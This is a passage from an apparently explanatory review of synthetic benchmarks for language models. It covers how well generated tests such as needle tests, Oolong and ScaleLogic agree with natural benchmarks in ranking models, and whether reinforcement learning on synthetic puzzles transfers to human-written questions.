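| Model | Needle test | Questions with retrieved passages | Ranking passages by relevance | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36 | 71 | 60 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 56 | 25 | 8 |
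| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 60 | 14 | 3 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100 | 57 | 15 | 3 |

Four of these models got perfect scores on the needle test, although GPT-4o was far better than the other three at citing its sources. The only low scorer among these models was one of the two best at everything else. Across all 35 models, most needle-test scores were either perfect or near zero.

Versions with several similar needles, only one of which is correct, produced scores that were more evenly spread between 0% and 100% and correlated more closely with the realistic tasks. Yen and colleagues therefore kept some of these harder versions in their benchmark. But the best quick substitute for the other realistic tasks was question answering over retrieved passages, for example with HotpotQA's questions. Every passage in that test is related to the question, so the model has to tell relevant text from text that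 only looks relevant.

The realistic tasks didn't always rank models alike either. Scores for citing sources and for learning a new task from many examples both correlated poorly with scores on the other tasks. A synthetic test can't match every natural test's ranking if those rankings differ, so correlations below 0.8 aren't unique to synthetic tests.

Most of the synthetic tasks in this comparison test only whether a model can find a statement. We can infer little from them about StepGame or PhantomWiki, which also require a model to combine facts. BABILong would have been a closer test, but Yen and colleagues did not include it.

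*CoPE* (2026), a paper on a method for extending the length of text a model can handle, reports the same problem with needle tests. All the methods it compares were nearly perfect on two needle tests with texts of up to 64,000 tokens, although they differed clearly on real tasks. On a third synthetic test, which involves looking up numbers, every method scored about 35% at every length, so that test didn't separate the methods either, even though its scores were far from perfect.

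### Why the three studies differ

Liu and colleagues found that a synthetic test, WikidataSyntheticQA, agreed well with natural ones, while Sun and colleagues found low agreement and Yen and colleagues only moderate agreement. Part of the difference comes from which models each study compared. In Liu and colleagues' study, all ten pretrained methods beat all ten of the others on SQuAD. Suppose a second test preserved this gap but ordered the methods within each group at random. Of the 190 pairs of methods, 100 contain one from each group, so τ would average 100/190, or 0.53, even though the second test gave no information about which pretrained methods were better. WikidataSyntheticQA ordered the methods within each group much better than random, but the large gap still makes high agreement easier to reach.

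A study that compares similar models has no such advantage. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), for example, compared synthetic and human questions for question answering over retrieved documents, though a language model rather than a set of rules wrote the synthetic questions. The two sets of questions ranked retrieval settings for a single model fairly consistently, but not different language models. Someone could therefore rely on such a test to choose how many passages to retrieve, but not to choose a model.

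The studies also differ in whether the synthetic and natural tests reward the same things. WikidataSyntheticQA rewards knowledge of synonyms and categories, as SQuAD does. SCAN requires almost no knowledge of vocabulary, and the simplest needle test rewards only retrieval. This difference explains the results better than a general rule that synthetic tests rank models badly. Researchers therefore have to check agreement for each new generator and again when the models change, as FuzzySyntheticQA's failure on pretrained methods shows.

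### Rankings of current reasoning models

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is equally mixed. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest correlations. Its ranking of 28 combinations of model and reasoning effort had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad measure of model ability. The puzzles use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A question may ask for the smallest number of moves that puts three tokens in a certain place, or whether the system can ever get stuck.

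These puzzles contain no stories, so the agreement can't come from similar language. It probably comes from general ability, since the models range from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the strong ones tend to be better at almost everything. Koussios and colleagues found that a single common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores across the easy puzzles but only 79% across the hard ones, so scores on hard puzzles depend more on each model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort ranked first of 36 configurations on the easy puzzles, with 97%, but thirteenth on the hard ones, with 41%.

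The index also averages many abilities, and agreement can differ considerably between individual tests. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), models wrote out tree-shaped expressions so that another model could reconstruct them. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems in several languages, but 0.47 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. *ArgGYM* (2026) compares a generated test of defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, with other logic benchmarks. Across 12 configurations, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.82. Some of the disagreement is again due to scores that are close together. Two versions of Qwen3.5, for example, scored 84.4% and 84.8% on one of the other benchmarks but 22% and 39% on ArgGYM.

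*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a matched comparison for long texts. In both halves of the benchmark, a model must classify many small items and then count or compare them. In the synthetic half, a program collects items such as text messages and news headlines, adds dates and user IDs, and computes the answers. People wrote the items, so only their arrangement and the questions are synthetic. The natural half uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many times the players rolled the dice. The answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand.

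The published averages for 20 models give a τ of 0.59 between the two halves. Some of the smaller models received zeros for the longest texts because they couldn't process them, but these zeros have little effect on τ. It is 0.57 at lengths all 20 models could process, about 64,000 tokens in the synthetic half and 55,000 in the natural half.

Two reasoning models account for much of the disagreement. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 32% on the transcripts but 13% on the synthetic half, which is worse than guessing. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 20% and 0%. Bertsch and colleagues traced both failures to excessively long reasoning. The models tried to label every item, ran out of room and often gave no answer. Without these two models, τ rises to 0.73. The synthetic half revealed a real weakness, but it mattered much less on the transcripts, where many lines are irrelevant to the question.

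GPT-5.2, by contrast, fell behind because it left most questions unanswered. On synthetic texts of 256,000 tokens, it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5 was less accurate when it answered but had about twice as many correct answers overall. Ranking by total score counts a refusal the same as a mistake, although a user might consider one worse than the other.

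Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, obtained a much lower figure for Oolong's synthetic half, a Spearman correlation of only 0.17 with the average of three realistic benchmarks across 11 open models. Their own five synthetic tests, which hide small problems in long documents, had correlations between 0.77 and 0.95. Their version of the needle test reached 0.95, although the original did poorly in Yen and colleagues' comparison. In this harder version, the model has to find a question and also answer it. Scores ranged from 5% to 74%, which left plenty of room to tell the models apart. The test on logical relations between documents had the lowest correlation, at 0.77, and was also the hardest, with no score above 32%.

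Many of the 11 models are different sizes of the same few families, so such correlations may reflect size more than any particular skill. They are also of limited use for choosing between two strong models. In Oolong, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second of the 20 models on the transcripts but seventh on the synthetic half, behind GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Someone choosing between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini by their synthetic scores would have picked o4-mini, which scored 27% on the transcripts, compared with 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

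## Does training on synthetic questions improve answers about natural text?

Synthetic questions may be useful for training even when they are poor at ranking models. To test this, researchers train a model on generated questions and compare its scores on human-written questions before and after. If the score rises, something the model learned from the generated questions also helps with the human-written ones.

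Two more comparisons make the experiment more informative. Training the same model on an equal number of human-written questions shows whether the synthetic ones are worth using when human-written ones are available. Training it with rewards that don't depend on whether its answers are correct shows how much of the gain comes from side effects, such as learning to put the answer where the scoring program reads it.

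When training on synthetic questions improves a model's answers about natural text, the gain shows that the two tasks share some skill. It doesn't show that the synthetic test is a good measure, because a valid measure has to put different models in roughly the right order. Weight training may make someone a faster swimmer, but a weightlifting contest would be a poor way to choose a swimming team. The gain also doesn't reveal which skill the tasks share. The model may have become better at chaining facts, at understanding words such as "beneath", or at working through a problem carefully before answering.

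### Training GPT-2 on valid arguments

Students learn critical thinking largely by working through many examples of sound arguments, and Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) applied the same idea to language models in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*. They wrote 71 patterns of valid argument, all variations on eight simple ones, and used a program to fill them with subjects such as relatives, football fans and shampoo users. In one argument, every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James and no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore, so no workmate of Brad is a classmate of Theodore. They then trained three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to predict the next word in these texts and in an equal number of extracts from news stories and books.

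The largest of the three models learned more than the patterns it saw. In one test, the model is told that every philosopher is mortal and that Hermes is not mortal, and it has to complete a sentence about what follows for Hermes. After training on three patterns, none of which has this form, the largest model wrote that Hermes is not a philosopher in all 100 attempts, up from two before training. The smallest model, trained on the same texts, did so twice, and in another attempt it concluded that Hermes "is not an infrequent user of Neutrogena shampoo".

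Betz and colleagues next tried the models on four existing tests, without any training on those tests.

| Test | Task | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE diagnostics | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | gains of 5 to 17 points, depending on model size |
| SNLI | The same task with other sentences | gains of up to 8 points for the two smaller models, a loss for the largest |
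| Argument Reasoning Comprehension | Choose the unstated premise of an informal argument | no clear gain |
| LogiQA | Answer critical-thinking questions from China's civil service exam | no gain |

One item in the third test contains the argument that Miss America is good for women because it awards scholarships. The model has to choose whether the unstated premise is that scholarships let women study or that they take women from the home. The generated arguments state all their premises, so training on them gives no practice at supplying a missing one. The improvement on the first test is less surprising, because there the model mostly has to compare two sentences.

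Even there, better reasoning may not explain the whole gain. Betz and colleagues got answers from GPT-2 by joining the two sentences with phrases such as "Therefore" or "This rules out that" and checking which phrase made the second sentence most predictable. Nearly every argument in the training texts uses linking words like these, so the models may have learned what "therefore" signals as well as which conclusions follow from which premises.

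Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, objected that earlier collections, including this one and RuleTaker, used a narrow or arbitrary choice of logical rules. Their own generator uses the axioms of first-order logic, from which one can derive every other valid rule in several steps, though a model may not learn to find these derivations. It fills the proofs with random statements, about hamburgers for example, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. On EntailmentBank, a set of reasoning problems that people wrote, models trained on these proofs did better than models without such training.

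### SPARTUN and descriptions of real scenes

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi built a second benchmark, ReSQ, from people's descriptions of real pictures to test whether training on SPARTUN helps with natural text. Student volunteers spent about 210 hours writing yes/no questions about the descriptions. In one description, a grey car is parked in front of a grey house with plants on the balcony. Two of the questions are whether the plants are in front of the car (no) and whether the plants are in the house (yes).

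In each experiment, BERT trained first on a synthetic set and then on ReSQ's 1,008 training questions before answering 610 test questions. The comparison therefore shows what synthetic questions add to a small amount of real data, not whether they can replace it.

| Synthetic training before ReSQ | Accuracy on ReSQ |
|---|---|
| None | 57.4 |
| SpartQA's generated questions | 55.1 |
| SPARTUN with one expression per relation | 58.0 |
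| StepGame | 60.1 |
| Full SPARTUN | 63.6 |
| People, on a sample of the questions | 90.4 |

Always giving the more common answer would score 50.2%, so BERT on its own was not far above guessing. Training on SPARTUN raised its score by 6.2 points, but it was still almost 27 points below people. With 610 questions, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance, including the apparent drop in score from training on SpartQA.

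The two versions of SPARTUN differ mainly in wording. The simple version has one expression for each spatial relation, while the full version also uses alternatives, such as "over" and "north of" for "above". The simple version raised the score by less than a point. BERT therefore seems to have learned mainly more spatial vocabulary, rather than how to combine spatial facts better. StepGame, whose wording comes from crowd workers, also helped more than the two sets with a single expression per relation. In a separate task that requires no chaining, extracting the spatial relations stated in picture descriptions, training on SPARTUN raised BERT's F1 score from 69.1 to 71.2.

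Results on SpartQA's small human-written part were mixed. With SPARTUN, BERT's accuracy rose from 18% to 51% on questions about how two objects are related, but fell from 50% to 48% on yes/no questions, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 54%. The large gain may overstate the improvement in reasoning. BERT had only 149 human-written questions about how objects are related to learn from, and without SPARTUN it scored below the 25% it would have got by always giving the most common answer, so it may not have learned which answers were possible.

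### Four generators and five multi-hop benchmarks

Kabra and colleagues published a broader experiment in March 2026. They trained four small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on questions from four generators, training each model separately on each set of 10,000 questions.

| Generator | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| PhantomWiki | Given articles about 25 invented people, who is the friend of Alvaro Smock's child? | a list of names |
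| GSM-∞ | Given how the numbers of various schools depend on one another, how many schools are there in Clearwater Bay? | 8 |
| Family-Relationships | Noah is the father of Aiden, who is the father of Atlas. What is Noah to Atlas? | grandfather |
| Knights-Knaves | Angels tell the truth and devils lie. Logan calls Aurora an angel, Aurora claims that if Logan is an angel then Riley is a devil, and Riley calls Logan a devil. Who is what? | Logan and Aurora are angels, Riley is a devil |

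The main experiments used reinforcement learning. For each question, the smaller models wrote 16 solutions, and a program gave each solution a reward. In its standard form, the method (called GRPO) then calculates how solution *i* compares with the rest of its group:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Here *R*<sub>i</sub> is the solution's reward. Training makes solutions with a positive *A*<sub>i</sub> more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If four of the 16 solutions are correct, *A*<sub>i</sub> is about 1.7 for each correct one and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. A generator helps because it can supply questions easy enough for a weak model to solve occasionally, along with harder ones for later.

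Kabra and colleagues tested the trained models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks: HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultihopQA (another set of questions about Wikipedia), CofCA and SynthWorlds. For CofCA, people rewrote existing questions so that remembered facts would not help. A model wrote the text in SynthWorlds. The tested models always received the necessary passages mixed with irrelevant ones.

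All four generators improved the small models' scores on all five benchmarks. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained between 56% and 131% in F1 after training on PhantomWiki. These gains are relative to low starting scores, such as 0.14 on MuSiQue. The model started at 0.36 on HotpotQA, so even a 56% gain means a score of about 0.56. That is close to the 0.59 achieved by the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which has almost three times as many parameters.

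None of the invented facts could help with questions about Wikipedia, so the models must have learned something more general. Kabra and colleagues think it is the ability to combine facts, and they offer two more findings as evidence. Models trained on PhantomWiki and GSM-∞ improved on new problems from the same generators, including problems that needed more steps than any in training. On MuSiQue and CofCA, which list the correct answer to each intermediate step, the models' written reasoning contained more of those answers as training went on. The second measure is fairly loose, because it checks only that an answer appears somewhere in the reasoning, so a model that mentioned more names would also do better on it.

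Training the models in the same way on 10,000 real questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue still produced larger gains than training on PhantomWiki, and scores on each benchmark improved most with its own training questions. Some of that advantage may come from learning features specific to a benchmark, such as how its writers phrase questions. Even so, a developer who already has suitable human questions has little reason to replace them with synthetic ones, which are more useful where nobody has collected human questions.

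The gains were also less consistent for two stronger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Limited memory forced the researchers to use fewer solutions per question for these models, and they suspect that this weakened the training. But Phi-4-mini-reasoning, one of the four small models, also had 4 billion parameters and the same reduced settings, and it improved consistently, so this may not be the whole explanation. Models that already combine facts well may have less to gain from this training. However, the smaller Qwen3 and Phi models improved even though their developers had already trained them extensively on synthetic reasoning data.

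### How much comes from learning the answer format

The scoring program reads only the final answer, which the model must write between two markers. A model that solves the problem but omits the markers scores zero. To measure this effect, Kabra and colleagues trained the four small models with a reward for using the markers, whether or not the answer was right. The table gives F1 before and after this training.

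| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 → 0.64 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.48 | 0.27 → 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.20 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA rose from 0.02 to 0.43 after training that gave no reward for correct answers. Someone who trained the model on synthetic puzzles and compared only the scores before and after could mistake a gain of this size for a large improvement in reasoning. Its scores also levelled off quickly during training on the synthetic sets, as one would expect if much of what it had to learn was the format.

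Kabra and colleagues conclude that for the other three models, which already used the markers correctly, all the gain from synthetic training must come from learning to combine facts. This seems right for Qwen3-0.6B, which gained only 0.02 on HotpotQA from format training but 0.12 from synthetic arithmetic. It is doubtful for Qwen3-1.7B, which gained 0.05 from format training and 0.07 from synthetic arithmetic. The format reward could account for more than half of that model's gain, though the exact share is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about 0.02.

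The control also doesn't rule out that some of the remaining gain comes from shorter answers. Rewarding exact matches with the answer key teaches a model to leave out unnecessary words, which lower F1 on HotpotQA. The format reward doesn't teach this, since a model earns it with anything between the markers.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

GSM-∞ supplies worked solutions as well as answers, so Kabra and colleagues could also use supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate the solutions. They compared the two methods on two models, measuring accuracy on new arithmetic problems and F1 on HotpotQA.

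| Model | Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Generated arithmetic | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Generated arithmetic | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

They conclude from these results that supervised fine-tuning fails to teach models to combine facts and brings no improvement on real questions. This conclusion is stronger than the results support. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-0.6B's HotpotQA score by 0.04, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Given the standard errors, that gain could be chance, but it is not evidence of zero transfer. The small loss for Qwen3-1.7B could also be chance. Reinforcement learning clearly did better for both models.

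The comparison is also narrow because it covers only one generator, whose solutions are terse and peculiar, with lines such as "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2." Models that imitated these solutions learned a style that suits few questions about Wikipedia. They also had only 10,000 solutions to learn from, compared with about 160,000 produced during reinforcement learning.

The results for Qwen3-0.6B also illustrate why a gain from training on synthetic problems doesn't validate them as a test. Training on the generated problems improved the model's answers about natural text. But choosing between the two trained versions by their scores on the same kind of problem would have favored the one that imitated solutions (0.77 against 0.65), which did worse on HotpotQA.

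### Simple rules, richer logic and longer proofs

The choice of synthetic problem also matters. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (May 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues varied the logic and the length of the proofs separately. Their generator, ScaleLogic, writes facts and rules about people such as Alice, with random strings of letters in place of ordinary adjectives. The model has to pick which of four conclusions follows from these facts and rules.

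To create a problem, the program works backwards from each of the four conclusions, adding the premises that would prove it, then the premises that would prove those, until the proof reaches the required depth. It then breaks three of the proofs by removing one fact or rule, or by reversing a "not" where the logic includes negation. The wrong options therefore have almost complete proofs. This makes shortcuts like rule counting in SimpleLogic much harder to use, because all the options belong to the same problem and have similar amounts of supporting material.

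Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on five kinds of logic, each of which includes the previous one. They tested it on eight sets of mathematics and science questions, from competition problems to graduate-level multiple choice. Its average score before training was 49.4%, and the table gives the gains in percentage points. The proofs in the first column of gains are up to 12 steps deep, or up to 16 for the simplest logic.

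| Logic | What it adds | Gain at similar depth | Largest gain at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal" | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Conjunction | Rules with two conditions | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Negation | Facts and rules with "not" | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Disjunction | Rules that conclude "a cat or a dog" | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| Quantification | Rules about "anyone" | 8.1 | 10.7 |

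Richer logic also took longer to learn, so the gains might have come only from the extra training. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the models after about 100 training steps each, and the gain still rose from 2.3 points with the simplest logic to 6.3 with the richest. Longer proofs alone helped little, since even proofs of up to 96 steps in the simplest logic gave a gain of only 2.3 points.

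They describe the cost of training with a power law. If *D* is the depth of the proofs and *T* the number of training steps the model needs to reach 90% accuracy on its own kind of puzzle, then

*T* ∝ *D*<sup>γ</sup>,

where γ was 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth thus roughly doubled the training in the first case but multiplied it by six in the second. The formula fits the depths they tried very closely, though that was a limited range.

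More than half of the 10.7-point average gain across the eight test sets comes from three small mathematics contests. They have only 100 problems between them, but each contest counts as much in the average as a set with hundreds of questions. The other five sets still show an average gain of 7.3 points, so the improvement is not limited to the contests. None of the eight sets gives the model a long passage to read. The experiment shows that training on invented logic puzzles can help a model solve human-written problems, which is not quite the same as improving its answers about natural text.

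### What the model learned from the puzzles

Wang and colleagues also ran controls to separate correct reasoning from side effects. They trained each method on about the same number of examples, using the richest logic with proofs up to eight steps deep. The figures are percentages.

| Training | ScaleLogic puzzles | Average of the eight human-written sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.39 |
| Reinforcement learning, correct answers rewarded | 90.3 | 55.72 |
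| Reinforcement learning, only the format rewarded | 37.4 | 49.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, random rewards | 32.2 | 48.06 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.08 |

Format training brought no gain here, unlike for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so the improvement depends on rewarding correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning produced the best score on the puzzles but very low scores everywhere else. Overtraining doesn't fully explain this, because the model had already fallen to 25% on the human-written sets after seeing each proof once. Across these five versions of a single model, Kendall's τ between the synthetic and natural scores is zero, so the synthetic score doesn't predict how the versions rank on natural text, even though training on the puzzles can raise both scores.

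This is much stronger evidence against imitation than the arithmetic experiment, but the proofs again had an unusual style. The model trained to imitate them averaged fewer than seven logical statements per answer, compared with about 50 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the model's responses from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600. The starting model was a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning at length first, so part of what it learned from reinforcement learning may have been to reason at greater length. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer briefly, which would severely hurt its performance in competition mathematics whatever it had learned about logic.

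Training by imitation can also transfer, at least in weaker models. Betz and colleagues trained GPT-2 only to continue correct arguments, and Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi trained BERT only to reproduce correct answers. Both found some gains on human-written tests. But BERT was also trained on ReSQ itself, which could have reversed any harm from the synthetic data, and GPT-2 had no elaborate problem-solving methods for imitation to disrupt. The results are consistent with a narrower conclusion, that a modern model gets worse when it is trained to copy short, formulaic solutions. A fairer test of imitation would train one model to copy the long solutions that another had learned to write through reinforcement learning.

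A comparison with another kind of puzzle also suggests that logic expressed in sentences is not essential. In that puzzle, the model has to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables so that a list of conditions all hold. About the same amount of training on it raised the average on the human-written sets to 54.1%, compared with 55.7% for ScaleLogic. Careful searching and checking help with both puzzles, and that may account for most of the benefit.

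Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the statements in 1,768 of the model's solutions with correct final answers, and 94.6% of the statements followed from the given facts. This is reasonable evidence that the model mostly reasoned its way to the answers rather than just searching at length, although nobody had rewarded the individual steps.

Models trained on deeper proofs could solve deeper ones, but they did not learn a procedure that works at any length. Accuracy fell as the proofs grew, reaching the chance level of 25% at about three times the training depth. A model trained on proofs of up to 14 steps was right 40% of the time at 28 steps. This limit may matter little for questions about ordinary text, since HotpotQA's questions need only two hops. But it is evidence against the idea that training on a few thousand puzzles can give a model a general ability to reason through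 arguments of any length.

### Hundreds of generators instead of one

Richer wording helped in SPARTUN, as did richer logic in ScaleLogic. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) increased variety by having a language model write the problem generators. Given a keyword, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a program that produces problems at several levels of difficulty and checks the answers. In one example, the program fills a grid with random numbers, and the task is to find the path between opposite corners with the smallest sum. The program can calculate that sum exactly, so the answer key doesn't depend on a language model solving the problem.

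The code could still be wrong, so the language model also reviewed the programs and revised those with problems. The researchers then discarded programs whose harder levels weren't actually harder. That left 418 programs, which they used to generate 16,000 training problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives its scores in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before | After |
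|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, 23 kinds of reasoning task | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic in words | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The 27% improvement on BIG-Bench Extra Hard reported in the paper's summary is relative, and equals about three percentage points. The gain on BIG-Bench Hard is larger, but that benchmark is less independent of the training, because He and colleagues got their keywords by showing a language model one problem from each part of it and asking for related topics. Keywords of one or two words can't give away the answers, but they can make the training problems resemble the test. GSM8K is a better check on transfer to human-written questions, although its problems are short and ask for arithmetic rather than facts from a passage.

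To reduce the contribution from learning the answer format, He and colleagues began with a model that already followed instructions. This precaution isn't sufficient in general, since a smaller Instruct model from the same Qwen2.5 family gained 0.41 on HotpotQA from format training alone. A comparison on BIG-Bench Hard is more reassuring. The trained model without any examples beat the original model with three worked examples by nearly five points, and worked examples normally show a model what form its answer should take.

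In another experiment, He and colleagues kept the total number of training problems the same and varied the number of generators that produced them. More generators gave substantially better results. Problems from one generator share templates and a few ways of reaching an answer, so a model can improve on them by learning things that don't help on other problems.
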